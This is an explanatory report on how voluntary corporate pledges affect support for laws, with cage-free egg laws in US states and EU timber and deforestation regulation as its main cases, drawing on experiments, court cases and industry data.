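Most of these experiments treat pledges and laws as alternatives, but governments can combine the two. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021), in *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*, studied arrangements in which firms act voluntarily within a framework that the state sets. They showed 1,941 Swiss adults five pairs of policies on either pesticides or fossil fuel financing. Each policy had four features, which varied at random, and respondents chose one policy from each pair.

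Support rose when a policy included monitoring, transparency and a trigger for new legislation if voluntary action failed. The results were similar for both issues. Many citizens seem willing to let firms act voluntarily first, as long as someone monitors them and a law is ready if they fail. Kolcava and Bernauer (2021), in *Greening the Economy through Voluntary Private Sector Initiatives or Government Regulation?*, found a related pattern among 1,677 Swiss respondents. People who saw the state and companies as working together were more favourable to self-regulation. This is only a correlation, and people who already favour self-regulation may be more likely to see cooperation.

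A legislature that adds monitoring to a pledge may improve what firms do but weaken public demand for a stricter law later. Monitoring makes voluntary action more credible, and credible initiatives were the ones that substantially reduced Swiss support for state intervention. A trigger helps because lawmakers agree in advance what will happen if the pledge fails, so they don't have to rebuild public support at that point.

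### Who gets the credit

Whether legislators respond to a campaign also depends on whether they expect voters to thank them. Druckman and Valdes (2019), in *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness*, tested this on American state legislators and their staff. Participants read a constituent's message about a $15 minimum wage. One version cited a campaign to boycott companies, another cited a campaign to lobby the legislature, and a control group read about neither campaign.

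The researchers received 663 responses. Their questions included how much credit voters would give the legislature for a change in the minimum wage and how likely the respondent was to sponsor a bill. The table shows the estimated probabilities of a favourable answer. The control figures are approximations derived from the coefficients in the paper's appendix.

| | Lobbying message | Boycott message | Control |
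|---|---|---|---|
| Expects voters to credit the legislature | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Willing to sponsor a bill | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Legislators who read about a boycott expected the interest group to get much more of the credit and themselves to get less. The difference in sponsorship is less certain. The p-value is 0.12, so a gap at least this big would appear about one time in eight if the two messages had the same effect.

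In the experiment, a boycott may make legislators less willing to act than lobbying does, but it seems to make them slightly more willing than no campaign at all, though that difference is also uncertain (p is about 0.08). Activists who could realistically lobby for a law may therefore lose some legislative support by targeting companies instead, while those who turn to companies because the legislature is closed to them probably lose nothing and may gain a few sponsors.

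The messages differed more clearly in whether they made respondents willing to move their own position on the minimum wage. Lobbying made them more willing, while the boycott had almost no effect. This may be because a lobbying campaign shows legislators what constituents want from them, whereas a boycott shows what constituents want from companies.

These are statements of intention, some of them by staff, and the United States has about 7,400 state legislators, so those who answered may not be typical. The messages also described campaigns rather than pledges that companies had already made. A pledge could strengthen the effect, since a legislator can claim less credit for requiring firms to do what they have already promised. It could also weaken the effect, because the bill would face less opposition and be easier for the legislator to support.

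The Swiss study of co-regulation found that citizens held parliament somewhat less responsible for a policy's results when people outside government had helped to design it. Legislators who expect to share the credit for such a policy therefore seem to be right. They would also share the blame, which might attract them to a joint scheme on an issue where they expect trouble.

### Announcements that raise support

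In two studies of contested practices, such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry, Dana and Nadler found that public support for a law could increase when companies announced changes. The effect varied with people's political orientation. This finding seems to contradict the American and Swiss evidence on substitution.

*Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, a project description by the American Bar Foundation, which helped to fund the research, uses McDonald's as an example. If the company stops selling eggs from caged hens, its customers might become more supportive of a ban on cages. Besides alerting people to the problem, the announcement may persuade those who distrust animal campaigners, because a hamburger chain now shares the campaigners' view. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could cite such corporate endorsements when they explain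 a bill to the public.

The conflict with Malhotra and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, because the two sets of experiments compared different things.

| | Malhotra and colleagues | Dana and Nadler |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate action | Imaginary programmes that half or all of an industry joins | Announced changes to corporate practices |
| Possible law | Much stricter than the programme | Requires the practice that companies have adopted |
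| Effect on support for the law | Falls, mostly when the whole industry joins | Can rise, depending on political orientation |

A pledge's effect on support for a law probably depends most on how strict the law is. A promise to label genetically modified food gives people a reason to think that a ban is excessive, but much less reason to oppose a law that requires labels. It may even reassure them that labels are practical. The same pledge could therefore raise support for one law and lower it for another. In a hypothetical case, a pledge to halve the use of a pesticide might raise support from 50% to 60% for a law that requires the same cut, and lower support for a complete ban from 50% to 35%. Public opinion would have moved towards the level of the pledge from both directions.

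If this is right, campaigners should find the public more receptive after a pledge if they want a law that binds the remaining firms to the same standard, but more resistant if they see the pledge as a first step towards something much stricter. This interpretation combines two separate results, because no single experiment here varied both the strictness of the law and the strength of the pledge.

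The effect on support also depends on how many firms make a pledge. An announcement by one company leaves most of the industry unchanged, and even a programme covering half an industry reduced support for a strict rule by only 2 or 3 points among Audubon affiliates. With a loss this small, a slight gain from publicity or endorsement could leave support higher than before.

The experiments on substitution were also poorly suited to detecting any gain in support from publicity. In the question about genetically modified food, respondents read arguments for and against a ban before they learned of the companies' promise. In Kolcava's greenwashing experiment, everyone read an introduction to the issue, including the group that learned nothing about firms' voluntary measures. These designs sensibly isolate a pledge's effect on informed people, but they remove most of the effect that a real announcement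 could have by drawing public attention to a neglected issue. Activists would also be a poor group for studying this effect, since they already know about the issue.

Partisan differences in how voters react to a pledge can matter even if they cancel out across the population. Suppose a pledge raises support for a bill by 8 points among one party's voters and lowers it by 8 among the other's. If the parties are equally large, average support doesn't change, but the bill could still gain or lose votes because each legislator listens mainly to one group of voters. On a deadlocked issue, the important reaction is in the districts of the few legislators whose votes decide the matter.

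### How many people notice

In a survey, everyone assigned to read about a pledge does so, but in ordinary life most people never hear of most pledges, and those who do may not care. *Impact Of Corporate Commitments On Public Attitudes*, by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, examined public comments about real cage-free pledges. Many comments were apathetic, mostly jokes and dismissive remarks, and few people said they would change what they bought. People who comment online are not typical of the public, but they had at least noticed the news, so the rest of the population was probably even less interested.

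The likely effect on voters depends heavily on how many of them hear of a pledge. If a pledge lowers support by 14 points among those who hear of it, and one voter in ten does, average support falls by 1.4 points. Few legislators would notice a change that small. The gains that Dana and Nadler found would shrink in the same way.

Activists and officials are more likely than the general public to hear of a pledge, because following such news is part of what they do. If nearly all of them hear of it, most of the 14-point effect could also occur outside the survey. A pledge is therefore more likely to affect a law by persuading organised supporters to move on to another issue than by changing public opinion.

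The effect may also weaken over time. The experiments recorded opinions soon after people read about a pledge, but a law can take years to pass, and by then the firms will have kept their promise or broken it. Activists who relaxed when an industry made its pledge might return if it fails. Kolcava's results suggest that they shouldn't count on the public to draw attention to a broken pledge, so Kolcava recommends keeping up petitions and organised campaigns. The Swiss initiative had an organised campaign behind it, which helps to explain how its supporters could bring the proposal back after losing.

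## How pledges give firms a reason to support a law: cage-free eggs

Companies often have more influence than voters over laws that would bind them, and pledges can change what those companies want. Grocers, restaurants and caterers made most of the cage-free promises, but egg producers pay for the new barns, so producers may come to want a law that binds their rivals.

*The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards* (Mendez and Peacock, 2023) cites industry estimates that going cage-free costs American producers $30 to $40 a hen. Cage-free eggs also cost about 36% more to produce, according to *Will Companies Make Good on Cage-Free Pledges?* (Bollard, 2019), a newsletter by the head of Coefficient Giving's farm animal programme.

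Suppose a dozen eggs cost $1.00 to produce with cages and $1.36 without. A producer with a million hens converts to cage-free because a grocer has promised to buy only cage-free eggs. If the grocer breaks the promise and the producer has to sell at an ordinary price of $1.10, it loses 26 cents a dozen, or about $6 million a year. The producer therefore has reason to support a law against selling eggs from caged hens, which would take the cheaper eggs off the market. A rival with a million caged hens has good reason to oppose the law, because it would have to spend $30 million to $40 million to comply.

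Producers that have converted to cage-free housing want a law partly because they can't rely on buyers to keep their pledges. If every buyer did, these producers would have little need for one. They also need the law to cover sales, because if it bound only the farms in one state, those farms would still have to compete with cheap eggs from other states.

Pledges can help legislators too. Millions of hens already living without cages show that compliance is feasible, and drafters can copy a definition from producers' written standards. California's first hen law, a 2008 ballot measure called Proposition 2, required only that hens could turn around, lie down, stand up and extend their limbs. Mendez and Peacock note that some producers complied by switching to enriched cages, which are larger and have perches and nests. After the 2008 vote, most of the largest American food companies promised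 to go cage-free. Proposition 12, which voters passed in 2018, banned cages and took its floor-space requirement from the egg industry's 2017 guidelines for cage-free barns. But drafters already had a legal model, because Switzerland had banned all cages in 1992.

### California's egg farmers change sides

The clearest case of producers defending a law to protect their investment comes from California. The Association of California Egg Farmers opposed Proposition 2 in 2008. Two years later, the legislature applied the measure's standard to all eggs sold in the state, wherever the hens lived. Other egg-producing states were furious, and the governor of Iowa, the largest producer among them, called California "dead wrong", as Pew Charitable Trusts' *Interstate egg fight erupts over cramped hen cages* (2014) recounts.

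An association of California egg farmers, whose members own half of the state's laying hens, joined a lawsuit in 2014 to defend the sales law against a coalition of states. In August 2025 it asked to join another to defend the law against the federal government. Daily Journal's *California egg farmers reverse course, defend welfare laws in federal suit* (2025) quotes the association's lawyer, who argued that members benefit from "a stable consumer egg demand in California" and have invested heavily in better housing.

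This case shows that an industry can come to defend a rule it fought, once it has paid to comply. But these farmers had converted because a law required it, so the case is not evidence that pledges have the same effect.

The car industry offers a closer parallel. Ford, Honda and other carmakers voluntarily agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the first Trump administration's national rules required. In 2022, five carmakers went to court to defend the state's authority to set its own standards. They had agreed to build cleaner cars and stood to lose if competitors didn't have to.

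### Laws came before the pledges as well as after

Much of the legal activity on cage-free eggs came before the wave of pledges that began in 2015, which suggests that pledges were not the main cause of cage-free laws.

| Period | Laws and attempts at laws | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2010 | California voters pass Proposition 2 (2008). Michigan requires more space for hens (2009). California extends its standard to all eggs sold in the state (2010). | Whole Foods and a few other retailers go entirely cage-free. Some fast-food chains promise to buy 2–5% cage-free eggs. |
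| 2011–2014 | Egg producers and the Humane Society ask Congress for a national standard. Congress refuses. | Two large caterers make partial pledges. The Humane Society's corporate campaigns focus mostly on pigs. |
| 2015–2017 | California's 2008 and 2010 laws take effect. Massachusetts voters ban the sale of eggs from caged hens (2016). | More than 200 American companies pledge to go cage-free. |
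| 2018–2022 | California voters pass Proposition 12 (2018). Washington, Oregon and Michigan pass cage-free laws (2019), then Colorado (2020), Nevada and Utah (2021). Arizona adopts a rule (2022). | Most large American companies have already pledged. Some miss their first deadlines. |

The early laws probably helped produce the pledges. Bollard (2017), in *Why Are US Corporate Cage-Free Campaigns Succeeding?*, lists the California and Michigan laws among the background factors that prepared companies for the campaigns. California's sales law took effect on 1 January 2015, just as campaigners began to focus seriously on cages. By April 2017 the campaigners had pledges from all 25 of the largest American grocers and 16 of the 20 largest fast-food chains. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that the pledges would affect about 225 million hens, or 70% of the non-organic flock. Bollard is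 confident that the pledges would not have happened without the campaigns, but suggests that much of the later success may have been inevitable after the first few pledges. Bollard's employer paid for many of the campaigns, so it had an interest in their success.

#### The federal law that failed

Egg producers had asked for a binding national rule before most of these pledges existed. In July 2011, the United Egg Producers, the industry's main trade association, and the Humane Society of the United States, now called Humane World for Animals, agreed to seek one together. Their bill would have required producers to move hens from ordinary cages to enriched ones with almost twice the space, and would have banned the sale of eggs that did not meet the standard. In return, the Humane Society immediately suspended its campaigns for state ballot measures, according to the Congressional Research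 Service's *Table Egg Production and Hen Welfare*.

The producers' stated reason was that differing state laws would disrupt their market. Food Safety News' *Who really benefits from the egg industry deal* argues that producers' biggest gain was a federal override of those laws. It adds that in some states the industry had accepted legislation only because a ballot measure was likely to pass. Producers particularly wanted to avoid a cage-free requirement. In PR Newswire's *Egg Farmers Warn That Egg Prices Could Double Without Congressional Legislation*, they said that cage-free eggs cost $2.58 a dozen, compared with $1.28 for ordinary ones, and that only 5% of consumers bought them.

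Other livestock farmers defeated the bill. The egg association represented 87% of national production, according to Food Safety News' *Livestock groups, egg industry at odds over HSUS deal*, but pork and beef producers feared the bill would set a precedent for federal rules on their own animals. The deal collapsed in 2014.

The prospect of a law had held back the campaigns for three years. The Humane Society stopped its ballot drives and turned its corporate work mainly to gestation crates, the narrow stalls that confine pregnant pigs. The failure of this moderate bill probably made it easier to win more ambitious pledges. If Congress had passed it, producers across the country would have bought enriched cages, and campaigners would have had a much harder time persuading grocers to demand that producers scrap them.

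The episode also helps separate the effect of pledges on whether producers would accept a law from their effect on which law producers would accept. Producers were willing to accept a law without pledges, because state laws and ballot threats had made the old system risky. After 2015, the kind of law they would accept changed. Producers had warned Congress in 2012 that states might require cage-free eggs, but in 2019 producers in Michigan asked their legislature to require them.

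### What producers wanted in Michigan

Michigan's 2009 law gave producers about ten years to provide each hen with a square foot of space, which they could do with larger cages. The egg industry supported the law as a compromise. By the time the deadline approached, however, the industry's largest customers had promised to buy only cage-free eggs by 2025. A producer that installed larger cages to comply would have had to replace them within a few years to supply those customers.

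Producers therefore asked for more time. A 2018 bill would have delayed the 2009 standards and, from October 2025, banned the sale of eggs from closely confined hens, including eggs from other states, according to WKAR's *Michigan Lawmakers Look To Delay Cage-Free Ban For Hens* (2018). The egg industry's state association, Michigan Allied Poultry Industries, supported the bill, but the Michigan Farm Bureau, which represents farmers of all kinds, opposed it, as WATTAgNet's *Michigan cage free bill passes Senate agriculture committee* reports. As in Congress, egg producers who stood to gain from a rule faced resistance from the rest of agriculture.

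The outgoing governor, Rick Snyder, vetoed the bill. KORN Radio's *Michigan’s poultry industry disappointed in governor’s veto* reports that farmers had hoped the bill would align the law with the pledges of McDonald's, the grocer Meijer and others.

A second bill succeeded in 2019, replacing the square-foot rule with a cage-free requirement for both farms and shops. Allison Brink, the director of the poultry association, told CBS News that "our law really needs to synchronize with the marketplace". The bill's sponsor, Senator Kevin Daley, gave the same reason in CSG Midwest's *Michigan alters timeline for new rules on housing for egg-laying hens*, saying the law matched retail and restaurant commitments for 2025.

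These statements are unusually direct evidence that pledges shaped a law, and they also fit the investment argument. When the association urged legislators to pass the bill, 8.5 million Michigan hens, or 56% of the flock, were already cage-free, according to Morning Ag Clips' *MAPI applauds cage free egg bill*. Caged eggs could therefore undercut the producers, or the parts of their businesses, that kept most of the flock. The association told Brownfield Ag News that converting all 15 million hens would cost more than $600 million (*Michigan Senate passes cage-free egg bill*).

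But the producers also got a delay. Bollard's 2019 newsletter describes them as lobbying to postpone the ban they had once supported. They would have had to meet the square-foot rule in April 2020, but the new law gave them until the end of 2024. Producers might have accepted any new standard that came with so much extra time, and the pledges gave them a respectable reason to ask for it.

MIRS's *Crack Down On Cage Free Mandate In The Works* reports that the compliance date first moved from 2020 to December 2025, and the Humane Society then negotiated it back to the end of 2024. Campaigners could have kept the 2009 law's deadline by blocking the bill, as Snyder's veto had done. Instead, they gave up an early but weak rule for a later, stronger one, which the customers' pledges had made affordable for the industry.

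The vote in the legislature is weaker evidence of what politicians thought of the hen rules. According to the Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency's summary, the rules were one part of a long bill that also dealt with diseased deer and poultry exhibitions. Some members may have cared more about those parts.

Senator McBroom, who opposed the law, thought it mainly served large companies. He argued that it would raise egg prices and squeeze out small family farms, according to the radio station KBEAR 102. If so, larger producers may have supported the law to raise their rivals' costs, and they would have gained from it even if no grocer had made a pledge. In Michigan, this motive is hard to distinguish from the motive created by pledges, because the producers that could convert most cheaply were also likely to have converted first.

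#### Ballot threats in Colorado and Arizona

In Colorado and Arizona, the threat of a ballot measure seems to have mattered more than the pledges. Animal welfare groups threatened to put a cage ban to Colorado's voters in 2020. Egg producers accepted a bill that gave them more time to adjust, and legislators from farming districts helped pass it. In Arizona, Hickman's Family Farms, the state's dominant egg producer, supported a cage-free rule while campaigners were ready to pursue a stricter ballot measure. When the legislature did not pass a bill, the state's Department of Agriculture adopted the rule in 2022.

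Ballot threats explain the timing of cage-free laws better than pledges do. Grocers had made the same promises in nearly every state, including dozens that passed no law. In several of the states that did pass one, campaigners could go directly to the voters, and voters had shown they would support a ban, as 77% did in Massachusetts. Pledges probably made it easier for producers to give in, because a producer that expects to lose its largest buyers of caged eggs anyway has less reason to spend millions of dollars fighting a ballot measure.

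The investment argument also applies less to laws that voters passed directly. A ballot measure can pass without producers' support, so in Massachusetts and California pledges could have helped only by weakening the opposition or by making voters more comfortable with a ban, as Dana and Nadler's experiments suggest they might. An industry's support matters much more in a legislature, where a few farm-state members can stop a bill.

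### Whether pledges really empty the cages

Pledges can give producers an investment to protect only if producers act on them. Mendez and Peacock, who worked at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tested whether producers do so, using data on 44 countries from 2006 to 2018. For each country and year, they recorded the share of hens in cage-free housing, the number of pledges to date, whether a law against cages was in force and how many birds had died in bird flu outbreaks.

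Comparing countries directly would be misleading, because shoppers' concern for hens may lead companies to make more pledges and also lead farmers to build more cage-free barns. So the researchers estimated how housing changed within each country as its pledges accumulated, adjusting for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affected all of them in the same year.

Each additional pledge raised the cage-free share of a country's hens by 0.035 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.06. This effect is small, but companies made many pledges. Canadian food businesses made 16 in 2017, which by this estimate moved about 0.56% of the country's hens, or nearly 147,000 birds, out of cages.

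The result depends on the statistical model. The researchers prefer one designed for shares, which must lie between 0 and 100%. In a simpler straight-line model, the estimate falls by more than half, to 0.014 points, and can no longer be distinguished from zero. They also tested whether companies made pledges because cage-free eggs were already becoming plentiful. They found no sign of this, but the test was too imprecise to rule it out. The researchers say they have moderate confidence in the findings.

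In an earlier model of the American market, Karolina Sarek also credited pledges with between 2.1 and 10 percentage points of the rise in cage-free production from 2005 to 2018. The range is wide because little is known about what producers would have done without pledges.

The estimated effect of a law within a country was 0.04 points and not statistically significant. This is poor evidence that laws don't work, because of how the data record them. The European Union's ban on ordinary cages, which allowed enriched ones, counts the same as a ban on all cages. Laws also count only from the year they took effect, although producers have to start building years earlier. When Mendez and Peacock compared countries that had a law throughout with countries that never had one, the gap in cage-free housing was 61 points. That figure isn't reliable either, because too few countries changed status.

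The study did not estimate whether pledges and laws strengthen or weaken each other's effects, and it recommends that funders pay for research on this. Either is possible. If a state bans the sale of caged eggs and its grocers have already promised to drop them, both measures require the same barns, so together they achieve little more than either would alone. If the grocers are about to abandon their promise, the law secures barns that producers might not otherwise have built. The study supports the first step of the mechanism, that pledges lead some producers to convert, but has no data on the second, that converted producers then help to pass laws.

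### Enriched cages in Europe and Britain

Producers tend to defend the systems they have paid for. The European Union decided in 1999 to ban ordinary battery cages from 2012, and many producers complied by installing enriched cages. Anyone who now proposes a ban on all cages has to overcome opposition from those producers.

In Britain, corporate pledges weakened this obstacle. Bollard reports that producers had spent £400 million on enriched cages but were removing them by 2019 because demand for caged eggs was collapsing. By the time the government proposed in January 2026 to end enriched cages by 2032, most large supermarkets had stopped selling boxed eggs from caged hens or promised to stop. The ban would mostly affect a shrinking part of the industry that sells to caterers and food manufacturers.

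The European Commission has moved more slowly. In 2021, after 1.4 million people signed a petition against caging farm animals, the Commission promised to propose a phase-out by the end of 2023. Ten food companies, including Nestlé, Unilever and Ferrero, had written in support of a phase-out, seeking to bind their competitors to a standard they had largely adopted themselves. Despite their support, the Commission missed its deadline, and it repeated the promise in 2025.

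### How well the laws have lasted

American egg prices reached record levels in early 2025, after bird flu killed tens of millions of hens. Politicians and lawyers began to attack the cage-free laws as a cause of the high prices.

| State | What happened | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | The state suspended its sales ban for 120 days in February 2025. | The suspension has run out. |
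| Arizona | The state postponed its cage-free rule to 2034. | A state judge struck the rule down in November 2026. |
| California | The federal government sued in July 2025. | A judge refused to dismiss the suit but allowed an immediate appeal. |
| Michigan | The federal government sued in January 2026. | A judge dismissed the suit in October 2026 without deciding whether the law is valid. |

Arizona's rule was vulnerable to a single lawsuit because an agency had made it. Going through the agency had let producers and campaigners avoid both a reluctant legislature and an expensive ballot fight. The owner of a Tucson restaurant then challenged the rule, and the central question was whether agencies or elected legislators should make such laws (Arizona Talks, *Eggs with a side of separation of powers*, 2026). The judge rejected the Department of Agriculture's claim to broad authority over the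 matter (Fischer, *Judge axes Arizona's cage-free egg rule*, 2026).

The federal suits rely on the *Egg Products Inspection Act*, a 1970 law on egg quality and safety that producers and campaigners had hoped to amend in 2011. In its complaint against California, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) argued that the state had imposed additional standards on egg quality, which federal law forbids, and that these had raised prices for American families.

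Neither suit has settled that question. In Michigan, Judge Jane Beckering found that the federal government had no standing, or legal right to sue, and did not decide whether the state's law conflicts with the federal one (Arney, 2026, *Federal judge dismisses Department of Justice lawsuit over Michigan’s cage-free egg law*). The California judge let the case go ahead but found "substantial ground for difference of opinion" about standing, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*. An appeals court may therefore have to rule on standing before any court decides whether the state and federal laws conflict.

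The timing of the price rise makes it unlikely that the laws caused it. California's sales law had been in force for a decade. By June 2025, wholesale egg prices had dropped 64% and retail prices 27% from that year's peak, according to Department of Agriculture figures reported by Courthouse News, though California's law had not changed. Cage-free rules do make eggs more expensive in normal times, as California told its voters in 2018, but a permanent extra cost cannot explain a spike that rose and fell within months.

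#### Why the Save Our Bacon Act left out eggs

Congress has also considered overriding state farm animal laws. The best known recent attempt was the Save Our Bacon Act. The House agriculture chair put its text into a farm bill in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's Animal Law & Policy Program. On 6 December 2026, campaigners celebrated reports that the final package, then heading for votes in both chambers, did not contain it. Humane World Action Fund's *Major victory for farmed animals* (2026) counts this as the fifth such attempt to fail since 2008.

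U.S. Congress' *Save Our Bacon Act* (2025) would have left laws protecting hens in place, though the same announcement describes it as a threat to them. The bill covers animals that farmers raise for slaughter or milk, and explicitly excludes those "raised for the primary purpose of egg production". It would have stopped California from applying its pork and veal standards to farms in other states, but would not have affected the state's egg rules.

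The exclusion makes sense if egg producers no longer wanted relief from the state laws. In November 2025, a group of House members opposed to the Act wrote in a letter (Office of Rep. Simon, 2025) that the United Egg Producers, which had led the campaign against Proposition 2, opposed reversing state cage-free laws. They added that many egg and pork farmers had already invested in the new systems. Wayne Pacelle, one of the campaigners who designed California's ballot measures, said in a statement from Animal Wellness Action that nearly half of American eggs were now cage-free and that their producers would have nowhere to sell them without the state laws.

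Pig farmers, like egg producers, faced corporate pledges and then California's Proposition 12. Beginning in 2012, more than 60 large food companies, including McDonald's and Costco, promised to remove gestation crates from their supply chains. Yet the National Pork Producers Council, the industry's main trade association, challenged Proposition 12 up to the Supreme Court, where it lost in 2023, and pork interests continued to press for a federal override. The council still opposes the law, even though some large companies, including Hormel, Tyson and Smithfield, supply pork that meets California's standard.

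Customer pledges were therefore not enough to make an industry support a law. The egg and pork industries probably responded differently because more of the egg industry had converted. Nearly half of the national egg flock lives cage-free, while economists who filed a brief in the Supreme Court case expected the vast majority of the North American pork market to continue with little or no change. Most pork producers still have more to gain from removing the rule than from protecting an investment in complying with it. They may also dislike the law for other reasons, so the comparison supports this explanation but does not prove it.

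#### How the pledges did under the same prices

Companies were falling behind on their pledges well before the price spike. By 2019 Marriott and Burger King had postponed theirs, Disney and Hilton had only partly kept theirs, and the supermarket chain Publix was warning that weak demand might keep it from reaching its goal. Costco had raised its cage-free share from 26% to 89% in about four years, but Walmart was at 14%. Sarek found that four food companies had kept about half of their earlier social responsibility pledges, and expected slightly under half of the companies making new animal welfare pledges to follow through.

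Most of the cage-free pledges fell due by the end of 2025. If companies had kept them all, about 225 million hens would have been out of cages, not counting organic hens. Coefficient Giving reported in 2025 that 46% of hens were cage-free. In a flock of 300 million, that is roughly 140 million hens, including organic hens and those that state laws require to be cage-free. So at least 85 million of the hens that companies had promised to free were still in cages.

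High prices probably explain only some of this shortfall, because a shortage can speed up the conversion to cage-free as well as delay it. After an earlier outbreak of bird flu killed 12% of American laying hens in 2014 and 2015, the price of ordinary eggs rose closer to that of cage-free eggs, and more shoppers chose cage-free. Mendez and Peacock cite research suggesting that producers who had to replace their flocks may have used the opportunity to build cage-free barns.

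The laws did better where they remained in force. Michigan's producers prepared for the deadline for years and have sold only cage-free eggs since at least 2025, their association told Heslip (2026) in *Trump administration’s challenge to Michigan cage-free law dismissed*. The state's grocers had promised to do the same by that year. They had also made this promise in states without a law, where many of their shelves still hold eggs from caged hens.

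Laws cannot account for all of the progress, however. Bollard's figures for California, Massachusetts, Washington and Oregon imply that a state needs about one cage-free hen per resident to comply with a sales ban. In 2025, seven states had such bans, those four plus Michigan, Colorado and Nevada. They have about 78 million residents, so their laws would require roughly 78 million hens, or a quarter of the national flock. The other 60 million or so cage-free hens lay eggs for organic buyers, other shoppers who prefer cage-free eggs, or companies keeping pledges that no law enforces.

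## How private standards are written into law: timber and deforestation

Some egg producers supported cage-free laws because they had paid to convert their barns. In forestry, private and public rules have affected each other for much longer. Campaigners and companies built a certification system for timber after governments failed to agree on a treaty. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe later passed laws on the timber trade. The two European laws draw on the private system, but neither accepts a certificate as proof of compliance.

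### The Forest Stewardship Council

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments failed to agree on a binding forest convention. Malaysia and other countries with tropical forests saw one as a threat to their control over their resources, and the summit produced only a non-binding statement of principles. The next year, environmental groups, timber traders and retailers founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which sets standards for managing forests and lets products from forests that meet them carry its label. Independent auditors inspect each forest. Companies that handle the wood on its way to the shop need a separate chain-of-custody certificate, which shows that they keep certified wood apart from wood the scheme does not allow.

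Corporate campaigns created much of the demand for certified wood. Home Depot promised in 1999 to give preference to certified wood after a campaign by the Rainforest Action Network.

Governments also helped the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). *Institutional Emergence in an Era of Globalization* (Bartley 2007) describes how Austria passed a law in 1992 requiring labels on tropical timber. Malaysia and Indonesia objected that it broke international trade rules, so Austria withdrew the requirement and gave some of the money for it to the FSC. A private label was safer from such objections because trade rules bind governments, not shops. The FSC displaced neither the forest convention, which had already failed, nor Austria's mandatory labels, which had been withdrawn over trade rules.

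Certification spread mainly where forests were least at risk. In *Overlapping Public and Private Governance* (2004), Lars Gulbrandsen found that most certified forests were in the temperate countries of Europe and North America, while deforestation was worst in the tropics. Tropical loggers whose buyers didn't require certification had little reason to pay for an audit.

### Laws against illegal timber

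In 2003 the European Union adopted an action plan on Forest Law Enforcement, Governance and Trade (FLEGT). Under the plan, the EU negotiated agreements under which partner governments license their timber exports as legal. These licences do a similar job to the FSC's certificates, but they cover only whether loggers obey the law of the country where they work, not how well they manage the forest.

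In 2008 Congress extended the Lacey Act, a 1900 law against trade in poached wildlife, to timber and other plants. The amended Act bans importing or trading wood harvested illegally in any foreign country, and it requires importers to declare the species, quantity, value and country of harvest of their wood. Congress did not base any of the amendment on private certification. A certificate may help an importer argue that it took due care, which reduces the penalty, but the government can confiscate illegal wood even from an innocent buyer. In 2015 the retailer Lumber Liquidators agreed to pay more than $13 million in a case over flooring made partly from oak cut illegally in Russia's Far East.

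The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 995/2010* (2010), known as the Timber Regulation, forbids companies to put illegally harvested timber on the EU market. The first company to sell the wood in the EU must also exercise due diligence by collecting information about the species, origin and supplier, assessing the risk that the wood is illegal, and reducing any risk that is more than negligible. Companies further down the chain need only record whom they bought from and sold to. The first seller may base its due diligence on a voluntary chain-of-custody system it already uses, but the EU did not adopt the Forest Stewardship Council's (FSC) forest management rules. Governments had never agreed on a definition of illegal logging, so the EU relied on the law of the country of harvest to define it.

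Scholars disagree about whether this narrower aim was good for forests. *Transnational Governance and the Re-Centered State* (Bartley, 2014) raises the possibility that legality rules will compete with the FSC. If buyers ask only for legal wood, a logger can supply them without paying to meet a sustainability standard. *Does California Need Delaware?* (Benjamin Cashore and Michael Stone, 2014) argues more hopefully that a modest legal requirement can attract broad support because it respects each country's sovereignty and benefits law-abiding firms, and that governments may later build stricter rules on it.

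### The Deforestation Regulation

The EU did adopt a stricter test 13 years later, though partly because the legality test had fallen short. An official evaluation found that the EU's rules had improved how countries governed their forests but had not met the goal of curbing illegal logging. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2023), or Deforestation Regulation (EUDR), cites an estimate that about 30% of the clearing for commercial agriculture in tropical countries between 2013 and 2019 was legal. A rule that covered only illegal clearing would not have addressed that share and might have led countries to relax their laws to keep access to the European market.

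The EUDR covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, oil palm, rubber, soya and wood, along with listed products made from them. A company may sell these goods in the EU, or export them from it, only if they meet three conditions:

- They come from land that nobody has converted from forest to farming since 31 December 2020. Wood must also come from forests that the harvest has not degraded since that date.
- Their producers complied with the laws of the country of production, including laws on land rights and labour.
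- A due diligence statement covers them. Since 2025 the smallest producers in low-risk countries can file a simpler declaration.

To prepare a statement, the importer needs the coordinates of every plot where the commodity grew and the outline of most plots larger than four hectares. If forest clearing on a plot breaks the rule, nothing from that plot can enter the EU market. Under the original text, national authorities must also check at least 9% of the companies that buy from high-risk countries each year, 3% for standard-risk countries and 1% for low-risk ones.

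Private schemes had used cut-off dates long before the EU did. The FSC normally refused to certify plantations that had replaced natural forest after November 1994, and Brazil's soy traders later adopted their own cut-off date.

### What a certificate is worth

Under both EU laws, a company may use a certificate as evidence when it assesses risk, but it remains responsible if that evidence is wrong.

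| | Timber Regulation | Deforestation Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Private certificate | Can support a finding that the risk of illegal timber is negligible, if the scheme meets four criteria | Can add information to the risk assessment, if that information meets the law's requirements |
| Government FLEGT licence | Settles that the wood is legal, so no further due diligence is needed | Settles that the wood is legal, but not that it is deforestation-free |

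*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 607/2012* (2012) lists the four criteria a scheme must meet under the Timber Regulation. The scheme must publish requirements that include all the relevant laws. Third parties must carry out checks, including field visits, at least once a year. The scheme must be able to trace legal timber at any point in the supply chain, and it must have controls that keep out illegal timber and timber of unknown origin.

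The importer also has to check the certification behind the label. Suppose it buys plywood labelled as 70% certified wood. Under the European Commission's *Guidance document for the EU Timber Regulation* (2016), it should find out whether anyone checked the other 30%, whether the auditor is in good standing, and whether the supplier's certificate covers this particular plywood. If the answers are satisfactory and nothing else suggests a problem, the importer can treat the risk as negligible and sell the plywood. Preferred by Nature, a non-profit certifier, quotes Commission advice to the same effect.

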